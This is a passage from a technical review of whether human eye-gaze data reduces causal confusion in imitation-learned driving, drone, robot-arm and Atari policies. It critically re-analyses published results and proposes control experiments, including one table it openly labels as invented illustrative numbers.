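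AutoFocus-IL, which uses no gaze, had the highest score in all four. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, maps the objects that matter for the recorded action, and the training loss penalises the network's activity elsewhere in the image. Like the rule-generated gaze, these maps cover known kinds of object. AutoFocus-IL's loss also differs from GABRIL's, so its lead might not come from the maps. The paper's text gives its lead over the best gaze method as more than 2.2 points on seen routes and 1.7 on unseen ones, but its charts show 7.1 and 1.5 without the icons.

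### Newer driving systems

Recent driving research often uses terms for human attention without recording eye movements. *GGDriver* (2026), for instance, uses "gaze" to mean that the network looks up image features along its own planned path.

*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded gaze, but to test a different ability. Its vision-language model names an important object, locates it in the image, and then writes a driving plan. The researchers trained one version to predict drivers' gaze, using 39,673 frames from four existing kinds of recording, including DR(eye)VE and BDD-A. For planning, they used objects that a human annotator chose and marked by hand after software screened the scenes for risk.

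They report that pointing to an object improved planning compared with reasoning in text alone. The planning test scores a four-second path for collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The result supports telling a planner which objects matter, but not the claim that gaze would reduce causal confusion, because the test doesn't change a misleading cue.

*Guiding Attention in End to End Driving Models* (2025) gets a large gain from an attention loss based on image masks instead of gaze. Policies were trained on 14 hours of driving in one simulated town and tested in another, in new weather. The loss raised the share of successful drives from 41% to 79%, with spreads of 8 and 13 points. Two methods that used the masks as input instead reached only 42% and 66%. With noisy training masks, the attention loss still reached 71%, so the masks may not need to be very accurate. A loss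 based on gaze might tolerate noise too, though stray glances are a different kind of noise from mask errors.

Nobody has shown that human gaze helps the strongest driving policies. Biswas and colleagues considered testing Transfuser, but it needs roughly a hundred times as much data as Learning by Cheating. Transfuser had a driving score of 0.53 when trained on a dataset of the smaller size.

### A test for one cue

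The fault that Biswas and colleagues saw at red lights would make a good test. The policy's car would start at a red light, with a route straight ahead and one car waiting opposite. The tester would run the scene four times, once for each combination of whether the policy's light turns green and whether the opposing car moves off, and record whether the policy's car sets off within five seconds.

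The policy's reliance on the opposing car is

R = P(sets off | do(light, opposing car moves)) − P(sets off | do(light, opposing car stays))

averaged over red and green. Its use of the light is the same difference with the two factors swapped. These are invented results for two policies:

| Own light | Opposing car | Behaviour cloning sets off | Gaze-trained policy sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stays | 5% | 5% |
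| Red | Moves | 45% | 15% |
| Green | Stays | 60% | 85% |
| Green | Moves | 95% | 95% |

Behaviour cloning has R = (40 + 35)/2 = 37.5 points, and the gaze-trained policy has R = (10 + 10)/2 = 10 points. Their use of the light is 52.5 and 80 points, respectively. Both measures are needed because a car that never moves has R = 0 and would look perfectly robust. In ordinary traffic, where the opposing car usually moves at green, both policies would set off 95% of the time and look the same.

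To reliably distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 15%, the researchers would need about 35 to 40 runs of each condition for each policy, at different junctions and in different weather. They should also train several policies per method, since one policy might learn the cue and another trained the same way might not.

This is a hard case for gaze because drivers look at opposing cars. The same scenes could also include the red circle from the AutoFocus-IL experiment, switched on or off regardless of what the car has just done. No driver looked at the circle. If gaze training lowers reliance on the circle but not on the opposing car, it mainly protects against cues far from where people look.

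Finally, the tests should include cases where the opposing car matters. One such case is a left turn across that car's path, with a green light for both, where the measure is how often the policy waits. A policy that has learned to ignore opposing traffic would do very well at the red light but would turn into the oncoming car here.

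## Testing in changed scenes with drones and robot arms

In the CARLA tests, a new town changed the junctions, traffic and scenery all at once. On a tabletop, researchers can keep the robot, task and target objects the same and change only the surroundings, for example by scattering distractor objects, removing a backdrop or switching on a strong lamp.

Suppose every demonstration shows a pink fork and a green cup on an otherwise empty table. The rules "reach for the fork" and "reach for the small bright thing" then produce the same movements, so the recordings fit both rules equally well. If a red pen is added to the table, a robot following the second rule may reach for the pen instead of the fork. Changing the scene after training can therefore expose a spurious cue that held-out demonstrations would not reveal.

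As with the retained scores in Atari, a smaller drop in score when the scene changes is evidence of robustness, but a higher score everywhere is not. Showing that a policy ignores a particular cue requires changing that cue alone. In experiments on drones and robot arms, there are many higher scores and a few smaller drops, but evidence that a policy ignores a specific cue is much rarer.

### A drone looking for a truck

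Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) first tested GRIL, which trains one network to predict both actions and gaze, on a simulated drone in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*. The drone had to find a yellow truck in a cluttered forest and fly to within five metres of it. The drone and the truck could each start at any of 25 locations, giving 600 possible pairs of starting positions. A person flew 200 of these pairs with a game controller, watching only the view from the drone's camera, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers trained the model on 180 of these flights and tested it on the other 20 pairs, with five flights for each. They repeated the whole procedure with six random seeds.

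They report that the gaze-trained policy completed the task significantly more often than behaviour cloning and took more efficient paths. But the test pairs used the same forest and truck as training. On average, each location was the starting point of about seven training flights, so a test flight usually combined a starting place and a destination that had both appeared in training, which is a milder change than putting new objects in the scene.

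Bera and colleagues manually removed one suspected cue, the drone's absolute position, so that the policy would have to rely on camera images instead of memorising coordinates. They still gave it the drone's velocity and a camera frame from eight steps earlier, both of which reveal what the drone was just doing. The policy could therefore learn to repeat its last action, and gaze can't prevent this.

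The later paper, *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, claims that GRIL beats several other gaze methods on this task and generalizes to scenarios absent from the training data. This is again a higher score in new cases, which doesn't show what the policy without gaze was getting wrong.

Robot-arm researchers began studying distractors at about the same time. In 2020, Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi published *Using Human Gaze to Improve Robustness Against Irrelevant Objects in Robot Manipulation Tasks*. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the methods that use gaze through masks, extra inputs, training losses or crops centred on the gaze point. Cropping is the most drastic way to deal with an irrelevant object, because an object outside the crop can't affect the action. However, an object right beside the target stays in the crop, and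 the robot needs a way to choose where to crop when no human is looking.

### Gaze recorded with different devices

People often demonstrate tasks to robots through a device, such as a hand-held gripper or a remote-controlled arm. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* tests whether the device changes where people look and whether that change affects the policy.

Eight people moved a fork or a spoon to a cup or a knife rest in four ways: with their bare hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a "leader" arm normally used to steer a robot, and with the leader arm while a second robot arm copied it some distance away. For each attempt, the researchers checked whether the person's gaze was on average closer to the object or to the hand or gripper. When the second arm was copying, gaze was closer to the object in significantly fewer attempts than with bare hands. People couldn't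 feel where the distant gripper was, so they had to watch it.

The researchers then trained a separate gaze predictor on the recordings from each device and ran all four on the same robot demonstrations, so the policies' training data differed only in the gaze labels. During policy training, a fractal pattern partly covered everything more than 30 pixels from the predicted gaze point. When the robot ran on its own, the policy received the ordinary camera image.

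Blending fractals into the image away from the gaze point is a rough version of the do-operator. The fractals are unrelated to the demonstrator's next action, so the surroundings predict it poorly and the policy has to use what lies near the gaze point.

The task was to pick up a pink fork and place it in a green cup. The researchers tested picking and placing separately, with and without distractor objects on the table. These are the successes out of 16 trials:

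| Source of the gaze | Pick, usual scene | Pick, distractors | Place, usual scene | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Leader arm alone | 6 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Leader arm with a second arm copying | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Placing gives the cleanest comparison because the policy without gaze and the one with bare-hands gaze scored almost the same in the usual scene, at 15 and 16. With distractors they scored 6 and 13, so nearly all of the gap comes from the bare-hands policy losing less rather than from better performance in general. If the two policies were equally good with distractors, a difference that large would occur only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). In picking, the bare-hands policy scored higher in the usual scene and also lost less with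 distractors.

Distractors did not lower the performance of the policy in the bottom row, but only because it was already very low without them. The policy probably did so badly because its gaze labels were often on the gripper, so the fractal pattern covered the fork. The researchers add that the robot's joint sensors already give the gripper's position, and that gaze split between several things is harder to predict.

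This is some of the best evidence that gaze can protect a robot against distractors, but it comes from one object and one destination, with 16 trials per cell. It also doesn't show why the policy without gaze did poorly. The policy may have reached for the brightest object, or the unfamiliar image may have made it perform worse in general.

Telling people to look at the fork while picking and at the cup while placing increased their gaze on those objects. This might be an easy way to make data recorded by remote control more useful. But the policy experiment used a task chosen from the recordings made without that instruction, so it doesn't show whether instructed gaze would help. Instructed gaze would also partly reflect what the researchers thought was important.

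### Vision-language-action models

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its attention weights determine how strongly each word or action draws on each patch of the image. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) adds a training loss that pulls the instruction's attention towards a gaze map. Like CGL, the loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the robot needs no gaze data when it runs.

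In their main experiments, Pani and Yang predicted gaze with a network trained on first-person videos of people. They ran it on existing robot demonstrations, which contain no eye tracking, so the gaze maps are estimates of where a person would look.

Pani and Yang ran their main tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The first three rows are averages over the three groups of tasks they tested with altered images, and the last two cover only the group about spatial positions.

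| Test condition | Without gaze | With predicted gaze | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual images | 87.3 | 95.1 | 7.8 |
| Changed lighting | 80.7 | 90.5 | 9.8 |
| Camera noise | 82.5 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Usual images, spatial tasks | 85.9 | 95.5 | 9.6 |
| One camera blanked, spatial tasks | 56.3 | 64.3 | 8.0 |

Pani and Yang conclude that the advantage of gaze training grows when the images get worse. Most of that advantage was already present with the usual images, where the gaze-trained policy led by 7.8 points. Under changed lighting it led by 9.8, so it lost about two points less than the other policy. When one camera went blank, the gaze-trained policy lost slightly more than the other one (31.2 points against 29.6).

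Changed lighting raised the failure rate from 12.7% to 19.3% without gaze and from 4.9% to 9.5% with it. The increase was two percentage points smaller with gaze but proportionally larger, since failures rose by a factor of about 1.9 with gaze and 1.5 without. The gaze policy already succeeded about 95% of the time under the original lighting, which left little room to show robustness. The table is good evidence that gaze improves the score in every condition, but weak evidence that it makes the policy more robust to changed scenes.

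The gain on the spatial tasks was also uneven. In these tasks the robot picks up a bowl from one of ten positions, and two of the positions accounted for more than four fifths of the gain. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, but fell from 80% to 73.3% when it was in a cabinet drawer. The gain would probably have been more even if gaze had corrected a general tendency to look at the wrong things. Gaze may have fixed one or two specific confusions, such as mixing up the bowl and the plate beside it, but the scores can't show that.

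Pani and Yang also tried a method similar to cropping, keeping the training images sharp around the predicted gaze point and degrading them elsewhere. Success on the spatial tasks fell to 78.5%, compared with 85.9% for the policy without gaze. They suspect that the robot needs the edges of the table and other surroundings to judge positions. Hiding the surroundings can therefore reduce performance even in a scene without distractors, as masking did for ViSaRL.

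On a real robot, after the full training, the same loss raised success from 32% to 44% at placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% at putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% at doing this with several cups. These tests didn't change the scene.

The GazeAct project, which shares two researchers with this work, used recorded human gaze instead of predictions. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations. On 18 real tasks, Pani and colleagues raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains of up to 25 points on single tasks. That average alone does not show how much success drops when the scene changes.

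GazeAct's operators also worked by remote control, the condition that produced the worst gaze in the device comparison. Differences in method may explain the different outcomes. A mild attention loss leaves the fork visible even if the gaze map is on the gripper, whereas the fractal pattern hides the fork. GazeAct's operators also watched close-up views from the robot's wrist cameras, where the gripper and the object are near each other.

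### Gaze Prompts and the coloured bowls

Zhou and colleagues had operators control a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. During training, software drew a small cyan crosshair on the robot's head-camera image where the operator was looking. When the robot runs alone, a small network predicts the gaze point from recent images and the instruction, and the software draws the crosshair there, leaving the rest of the image visible.

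With 200 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task, average success over six tasks rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. The improvement was significant on every task except folding a towel, where success went from 42% to 44%.

The researchers tested changed scenes on one task, stacking bowls. Three red and three yellow bowls stand on the table, and the instruction names a colour. The robot has to put the two far bowls of that colour onto the near one. In one test, they scattered objects the robot had never seen. In another, they removed the green backdrop used during recording.

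| Scene | Without gaze | With crosshair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 38% | 72% | 34 points |
| Distractors added | 40% | 68% | 28 points |
| Backdrop removed | 22% | 66% | 44 points |

The policy without gaze scored two points higher with the distractors, a difference of one success in 50. The crosshair policy scored four points lower with them but still led by 28 points (p = 0.009), down from 34 in the usual scene. This lead therefore reflects better performance in general. The test can't show that the crosshair protects against distractors, because they didn't hurt the policy without gaze.

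Removing the backdrop did lower both policies' success rates. The policy without gaze lost 16 points and kept 58% of its original success rate, while the crosshair policy lost 6 points and kept 92%. The crosshair policy's lead therefore grew from 34 points to 44. Of the two scene changes, only this one suggests that gaze added robustness.

The robustness claim is less certain than the backdrop test's p-value of 0.00002 suggests. That p-value compares the two policies in the changed scene, so it mostly reflects the 34-point gap that already existed in the original scene. The robustness claim depends on the further 10 points the gap grew when the backdrop changed. With 50 runs in each cell, the standard error of that increase is about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. Each policy also came from a single training run. Zhou and colleagues caution that these tests don't establish generalization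 to arbitrary lighting, unseen kinds of object or new places.

The backdrop test may not measure causal confusion. If the backdrop was there in every demonstration, it could not have indicated one action over another, so unlike the brake lamp, it was not a spurious cue. Removing it may only have made the image unfamiliar. A more direct test would record demonstrations with one backdrop for red bowls and another for yellow, then swap them.

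Zhou and colleagues did test a factor that should matter, by keeping the bowls where they were and changing only the colour in the instruction. The crosshair policy succeeded 84% of the time with red and 60% with yellow, compared with 40% and 36% for the policy without gaze. This suggests that the crosshair policy follows the instruction better. But a failure could mean that the robot chose the wrong colour or that it dropped the right bowl, and only the first suggests that it ignored the instruction. Counting the wrong-colour choices would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

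In changed scenes, the gaze predictor can put the crosshair on a distractor, a weakness that a training loss doesn't have. The predictor's average error was about 10 pixels on a 224-pixel image, but that was on held-out recordings of the usual scenes. The small drop from 72% to 68% suggests that it still worked with these particular distractors.

### Gaze that didn't come from people

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, borrow the word "gaze" for a map that involves no human eyes. They first train a VLA model on demonstrations and freeze it. They then blur small regions of the image, and mask whole camera views, to see how much worse the model predicts the demonstrated action. For a region S of the image I, the relevance is

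r(S) = L(I with S blurred) − L(I)

where L is the model's action loss. A second network learns to predict which regions have high relevance, and further training pulls the policy's attention towards them.

This should help when a policy attends to roughly the right things but too broadly. It is badly suited to correcting causal confusion. If a driving policy brakes because the dashboard lamp is lit, blurring the lamp makes its predictions much worse, so the lamp is assigned high relevance and the next round of training directs more attention to it. A driver's recorded gaze would give the lamp little weight. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the map inherits the first policy's biases, which may persist.

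In the usual scene, ActGaze raised the average success rate on four precise tasks, such as plugging in a connector, from 77.0% to 91.5%, with 50 trials per task. The researchers then tested one of the tasks, joining two LEGO bricks, in two changed scenes: one with extra bricks scattered around the target and one lit by a strong lamp.

| Scene | Original policy | ActGaze |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 18/20 | 19/20 |
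| Clutter | 13/20 | 15/20 |
| Strong lighting | 11/20 | 11/20 |

Zhu and colleagues write that the clutter result suggests ActGaze is less sensitive to irrelevant objects nearby. But ActGaze lost four successes to clutter and the original policy lost five, a difference of one trial. The difference between 15 and 13 successes also means little. If both policies were equally good and together succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, they would differ by two or more successes about 73% of the time.

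Twenty trials can only detect very large effects. The original policy succeeded 13 times, so ActGaze would have needed 19 successes for a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Reliably telling a true success rate of 75% from one of 65% would take over 300 trials per policy.

Both policies succeeded in 11 of 20 trials under strong lighting, but this doesn't show that they are equally robust, because their true success rates could still differ by around 30 percentage points in either direction. Gaze may plausibly make no difference here, since a lamp changes the whole image, including the bricks, and a gaze map can only mark particular locations. The trials show only that strong light probably hurt both policies.

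The robot in *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) learns for itself where to look. The paper compares it with a policy that uses a camera on the robot's wrist, testing both on a table scattered with colourful objects in the same positions. The wrist-camera policy often reached for the largest or most distinct object in view, following the "reach for the bright thing" rule. EyeRobot 2.0 reached for the correct object when looking at it and mostly missed otherwise. Its first grasp succeeded significantly more often than the wrist-camera policy's.

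While capping a marker, the same robot also sometimes gazes at a pencil pouch, which was always roughly straight ahead during recording. The pouch has no part in the task, but the robot may be using it as a landmark. To find out, someone could move the pouch six centimetres to the left and leave the marker and cap in place. If the robot's hand ends up three centimetres too far left, the policy takes about half of its aim from the pouch, and if the hand doesn't shift, the policy doesn't depend on the pouch. The same test would suit a policy trained on human gaze, because a person capping a marker has little reason to look at the pouch.

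## Checking that human gaze made the difference

Suppose a robot trained with gaze ignores the pencil pouch and a robot trained without gaze doesn't. The demonstrator's gaze may explain the difference, but so may other parts of the gaze method, such as a larger network or an extra penalty that would reduce overfitting even if the gaze map were uninformative. Researchers can rule these out by training another policy in the same way but without informative gaze.

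| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The network is larger | The same network, with the plain image in place of the gaze-masked one |
| Any extra penalty helps, whatever its map | Gaze maps shuffled between frames of the same game or route |
| Ignoring the edges of the image is enough | One fixed map for every frame, such as a central blob or the average gaze map |
| The map marks moving objects, which software can find | Motion maps |
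| The gaze came with extra demonstrations | The same demonstrations without the gaze |
| The gaze method had more tuning | The same number of settings tried for the baseline |
| Chance | Several training runs per method |

### The plain image twice

Saran and colleagues tested the first explanation on AGIL, whose second pathway receives the image multiplied by a predicted gaze map. They trained the same network with the plain image in both pathways, which gave it AGIL's extra capacity but no gaze. These are the average gains over behaviour cloning (BC) in 20 Atari games, with CGL for comparison:

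| Recordings per game | Plain image twice | AGIL | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.0% | 10.1% | 95.1% |
| 300 minutes | 28.4% | 52.3% | 86.2% |

With 300 minutes of recordings, the doubled image recovered a little over half of AGIL's average gain. With 15 minutes it recovered a tenth.

Game by game, the two networks were almost evenly matched. With 300 minutes, the doubled-image network scored higher in ten games and AGIL in nine. With 15 minutes, AGIL scored higher in ten and the doubled-image network in nine. The median gain with 300 minutes was 14% for the doubled-image network and 9% for AGIL. AGIL's higher average comes from a few games, especially Venture, where it scored 330 and the doubled-image network scored 43.3. Gaze may well help in Venture, but for a typical Atari game these results give little reason to prefer AGIL to a larger network.

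CGL has no second pathway, so network size can't explain its gains. It beat the doubled image in 19 of the 20 games with 15 minutes of data and in 15 games with 300 minutes. However, Saran and colleagues tried seven gaze weights for CGL, and the doubled image had no such weight to tune.

### Motion maps in place of gaze maps

Players often look at things that move, so a gaze map may help only because it marks moving objects. To test this, Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze map in CGL's loss with a motion map, the difference between the last and first frames of the four-frame input. They ran this test only with behavioural cloning from observation, which infers the demonstrator's actions from the images. They tried the same nine weights for both maps.

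With 15 minutes of data, gaze maps raised the average score by 160.9% and motion maps raised it by 134.3%. With 300 minutes, the increases were 343.6% for gaze and 212.9% for motion. Saran and colleagues conclude that gaze adds information beyond the motion on the screen.

With 300 minutes of data, gaze's advantage over motion depends on Centipede, where the baseline scored only 184 points and gaze improved on it by 4,460%. Without Centipede, and counting the same 16 games for both, gaze and motion each improve on the baseline by 108% on average. Motion maps scored higher in six of the 20 games and gaze maps in four. The scores were identical in the other ten, including four games where both scored zero. With 15 minutes of data, gaze still has a modest advantage without Centipede, with an average gain of 131% compared with 112% for motion.

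A network predicted the gaze maps from the game frames and an estimate of their motion, so this experiment compares a learned summary of the screen with a very simple one. It doesn't show what a player's actual gaze at each moment would add.

Motion maps might also do well in the planted-cue test. Saran and colleagues printed the previous action over the whole four-frame input. If the symbol is the same in all four frames, the difference between frames is zero where it appears, and a motion loss would push the network away from it just as a gaze loss does. They didn't try motion maps in this test, so we can't tell from it whether human gaze was needed to reduce the network's reliance on the symbol.

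### What trained agents attend to

The idea for CGL came from a study of agents that had never received gaze data. Saran and colleagues compared predicted human gaze in six games with the saliency maps of agents trained on reward, and the gaze for each game was closest to the map of the agent trained on that game. They scored the match using the divergence that later became CGL's loss, which rises when the agent ignores a place where people look.

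Saran and colleagues treat the agents from other games as equivalent to random attention maps. This baseline is generous to their claim because the score favours an agent that spreads its attention widely. For all five other games, the next-closest match was the Ms. Pac-Man agent, which may just respond to much of the screen. A uniform map of an 84 × 84 screen would score about 4.3 against a single gaze spot with a standard deviation of one visual degree, and less against the broader maps that a predictor produces. The Phoenix agent's score of 3.55 on its own game may therefore be little better than a uniform map's.

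A stricter comparison would use human gaze from a different moment in the same game. If the agent matched that gaze just as well, the agreement would only show that people and agents both attend to the parts of the screen where things usually happen.

The Breakout agent responded to more of the screen than the human gaze covered. The extra regions could contain real causes or spurious cues, since blurring shows only that the agent's output depends on them. Real causes seem more likely, because an agent that learns from its own score loses points when it relies on a cue that doesn't work. If so, a policy forced to match human gaze exactly might ignore useful parts of the screen.

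### Shuffled, centred and mismatched gaze

Saran and colleagues didn't train any policy on shuffled or centred gaze. Driving researchers have used centred controls in the highway tests of gaze-modulated dropout and in the experiment with high-resolution patches. But on one unfamiliar highway track, the control's central blob matched the driver's real gaze almost as well as the predicted gaze did. On a road like that, it is hard to tell from the control whether a policy benefits from gaze or just from ignoring the edges of the image.

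The comparison of recording devices for robot arms is close to a test of mismatched gaze, because the policies' training data differed only in where the gaze labels came from. Policies trained with gaze from people steering a distant arm, who often watched the gripper, did worse than policies trained without gaze, so where people looked clearly affected the result.

Shuffled gaze would be especially informative in the Atari test with a symbol printed in the corner. Players rarely look there, so a gaze map from any frame gives the corner almost no weight. If GABRIL kept as much of its score with shuffled gaze as with real gaze, the benefit would come from learning to ignore the corner, and a fixed mask could provide the same benefit without an eye tracker.

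### Finding the causes by trial

Some remedies identify spurious cues without asking where anyone looked. De Haan and colleagues first split the observation into separate factors, then train one network to act on any subset of them. If G is a list of ones and zeros that marks the factors to keep, the policy is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where X ⊙ G sets the other factors to zero. Training uses random subsets, so the network learns a policy for each possible set of causes. The researchers then run episodes with different subsets and record the total reward.

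Suppose a driving policy scores 0 when given neither the pedestrian nor the brake lamp, 10 given only the pedestrian, 1 given only the lamp and 2 given both. Adding the pedestrian raises the score by (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 on average, and adding the lamp lowers it by (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5, so the method keeps the pedestrian and drops the lamp. Pong had 30 factors, which form over a billion subsets, but if each factor is assumed to add a fixed amount to the score, there are only about 30 numbers to estimate.

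In MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy that used the same kind of factors but had no planted cue. It also helped in Enduro. Splitting the images into factors lowered scores somewhat even without a cue.

In the other version, an expert says what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. This worked in MountainCar and Hopper and needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the states the policy reaches. It didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

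The trial-episode and expert-query versions of de Haan and colleagues' method both need factors that separate the cue from the real causes. When the team deliberately mixed the factors in MountainCar, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that this separation isn't necessary. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies the same search to the ordinary image features of a policy for a two-armed robot. They trained it in simulation with six distracting cubes on the table and tested it without them. They report that it did much better than the original policy and about as well as a policy trained on deliberately varied scenes. They also prove that the search can recover how the causes determine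 the action even when the features affect one another. But if a single feature responds to both the target and a distractor, the search can't remove the distractor's influence through that feature without also removing the target's.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both trial episodes and expert queries. They start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. An observed factor O counts as a possible cause of the expert's action A only if some variable S of the starting state passes two statistical tests:

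S is related to O at the first step, and S is related to A within the next H steps

If no state variable passes both tests, the method masks O permanently. At the start of a drive, for example, the driver has not braked yet, so the lamp is unrelated to the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian's image and the driver's braking both depend on that position. The method therefore masks the lamp and keeps the pedestrian.

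The researchers tested the method on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on a two-jointed arm called Reacher. A coloured square or a moving red dot showed the previous action. Across five training runs, the masked policy did much better than plain BC on both tasks and nearly as well as a policy for which they had covered the cue by hand. It still fell short of that policy on Reacher, probably because the factors weren't fully separate. They also prove that, given their assumptions and enough demonstrations, the method won't mask a real cause.

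This approach could in principle remove a cue that people look at. If researchers set the opposing car's movement independently of the traffic light, and drivers waiting at red don't respond to that car, the tests would find no link between the car and the drivers' actions. But the same mask applies at every moment, so the method should keep the car if the recordings include left turns, where it matters.

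### Hiding objects or pointing them out

OREO hides whole objects at random during training. If it hides the pedestrian and the lamp independently, each half the time, only the pedestrian is visible in a quarter of the braking frames, so the policy has to learn to use the pedestrian. In another quarter only the lamp is visible, and the policy can learn to use that too. Random hiding therefore makes a policy use more of the image without favouring the real causes. Pfrommer and colleagues similarly object that regularizing a policy to attend to several objects weakens its attention to a spurious cue but doesn't eliminate it. The Atari results fit this, since OREO kept no more of its score than BC did when the printed symbol was added.

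AutoFocus-IL asks a vision-language model which objects matter. Gong and colleagues show the model 25 frames from each demonstration and ask it to describe the task and list the objects that might appear. An object detector then finds and tracks those objects. Each time the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model sees the current frame and the recorded action, and selects the objects that were important for that action. The software draws a blurred spot on each and adds fainter spots from the four previous frames. The training loss is

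L = L_BC + λ ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

where g is the resulting map and ψ holds the network's last convolutional features. Activity outside the marked objects raises the loss.

AutoFocus-IL scored higher than all six gaze methods at driving in CARLA, but much of its lead came from the fainter spots marking earlier frames. Averaged over familiar and new routes, with and without the planted icons, it scored 41.0 with those spots and 28.3 without them. BC averaged 25.4, while GRIL, GABRIL and AGIL averaged between 33 and 35. So marking the right objects in the current frame alone was less effective than those three gaze methods. Gong and colleagues report a 104% improvement over BC, which is the average of four percentage gains. AutoFocus-IL's average score was 61% higher than BC's.

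They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with and without distractor objects in the background:

| Task | AutoFocus-IL | BC |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Lift a carrot, distractors | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Pull a pot | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Pull a pot, distractors | 6/10 | 0/10 |

The gaps in the last three rows are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers treated the four rows as separate tasks, each with its own 100 demonstrations, so the distractors were apparently present in both training and testing. The results therefore show that AutoFocus-IL learns better in clutter, but not what happens when a correlation from training breaks.

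CIVIL has the demonstrator point out the causes directly. In the example that Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, use, a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, the rule

target = w × cup + (1 − w) × (bowl + 10 cm)

fits every demonstration equally well for any w, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't reveal that w should be 1. So the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the task aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup".

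CIVIL trains in two stages. Software first blacks out everything except the marked and mentioned objects. The policy learns from these masked images, and some of its features have to reproduce the markers' positions. Then a second image encoder learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it runs. (Software also paints the markers out of the training images.)

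In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the centre, while every comparison method succeeded less than 20% of the time. Dai and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each policy on 100 layouts, so chance can't explain the gap.

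Extra data might explain part of CIVIL's result. Its second encoder also learned from additional scenes with random layouts, labelled with the block's position but not with actions. If some of those scenes had the block in the centre, the encoder had already practised locating it there. Scenes that separate the bowl from the cup also prevent one source of causal confusion. If the two are always side by side in the full images, the second encoder can infer the cup's position from the bowl, which brings back the spurious cue.

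### Gaze or a substitute

| Remedy | What people must do | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze loss | Demonstrate with an eye tracker running | Gaze matched to the policy's camera |
| Trying candidate causes | Nothing, or have an expert answer queries | Trial episodes with a score, and separate factors |
| OREO | Nothing extra | A way to divide the image into objects |
| Varied starting states | Demonstrate from states chosen at random | A scene that researchers can reset, and separate factors |
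| AutoFocus-IL | Nothing extra | A vision-language model and an object detector |
| CIVIL | Place markers and describe the task | Software that finds the marked and mentioned objects |

The best argument for gaze is that it comes from the person acting, while she acts. In the Seaquest example with two identical enemies, the player's gaze can reveal which one she is going for. A vision-language model would have to infer this from her recorded action, which fits both enemies if she fires when they are in line. A driver would probably look at a pedestrian who was already in view and steps onto the crossing, but AutoFocus-IL may overlook him because, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, its model assesses importance only when the set of visible objects changes. Dai and colleagues point out that people can't easily put everything they use into words, such as visual cues they notice subconsciously,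 and gaze may capture some of these.

People don't have to do anything new while they demonstrate, so the usual claim that gaze takes no extra effort is partly true. But someone has to calibrate the tracker, match the gaze to the policy's camera and discard failed recordings. In the virtual-reality driving study, only 17 of 28 planned routes were usable. By comparison, CIVIL's users needed less than 15 seconds to attach the markers for a coffee-making task.

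Substitutes for gaze also work on existing recordings. Gong and colleagues used GABRIL's driving data without its gaze, and they left gaze methods out of their robot experiment because those would have required special equipment or a complicated projection into the robot's camera. They also note that gaze usually lands on one point, while people also use peripheral vision, which is hard to model. The substitute scored higher in CARLA, and in another driving experiment, gaze generated by simple rules scored higher than human gaze. In Atari, however, GABRIL retained more of its score than OREO. Gaze therefore seems most worth recording when the relevant object changes from moment to moment and nobody can list the candidates in advance. If the cue is in a known place or the scene is easy to reset, covering the cue or varying the starting states is probably less work.

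### The runs that would justify the claim

To claim that gaze reduced causal confusion in an Atari game, researchers would need to train four policies on the same demonstrations: plain BC, and the gaze method with recorded gaze, with shuffled gaze, and with the average gaze map in every frame. If the method has a second pathway, they would also need a version that feeds the plain image to both pathways.

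The planted symbol should jump to a random place on the screen about once a second. If it stayed in one corner, the recorded, average and shuffled gaze maps would all give it almost no weight. When it moves, the average map often gives it weight, the shuffled map is no more likely to mark the ball than the symbol, and only the recorded map follows the ball.

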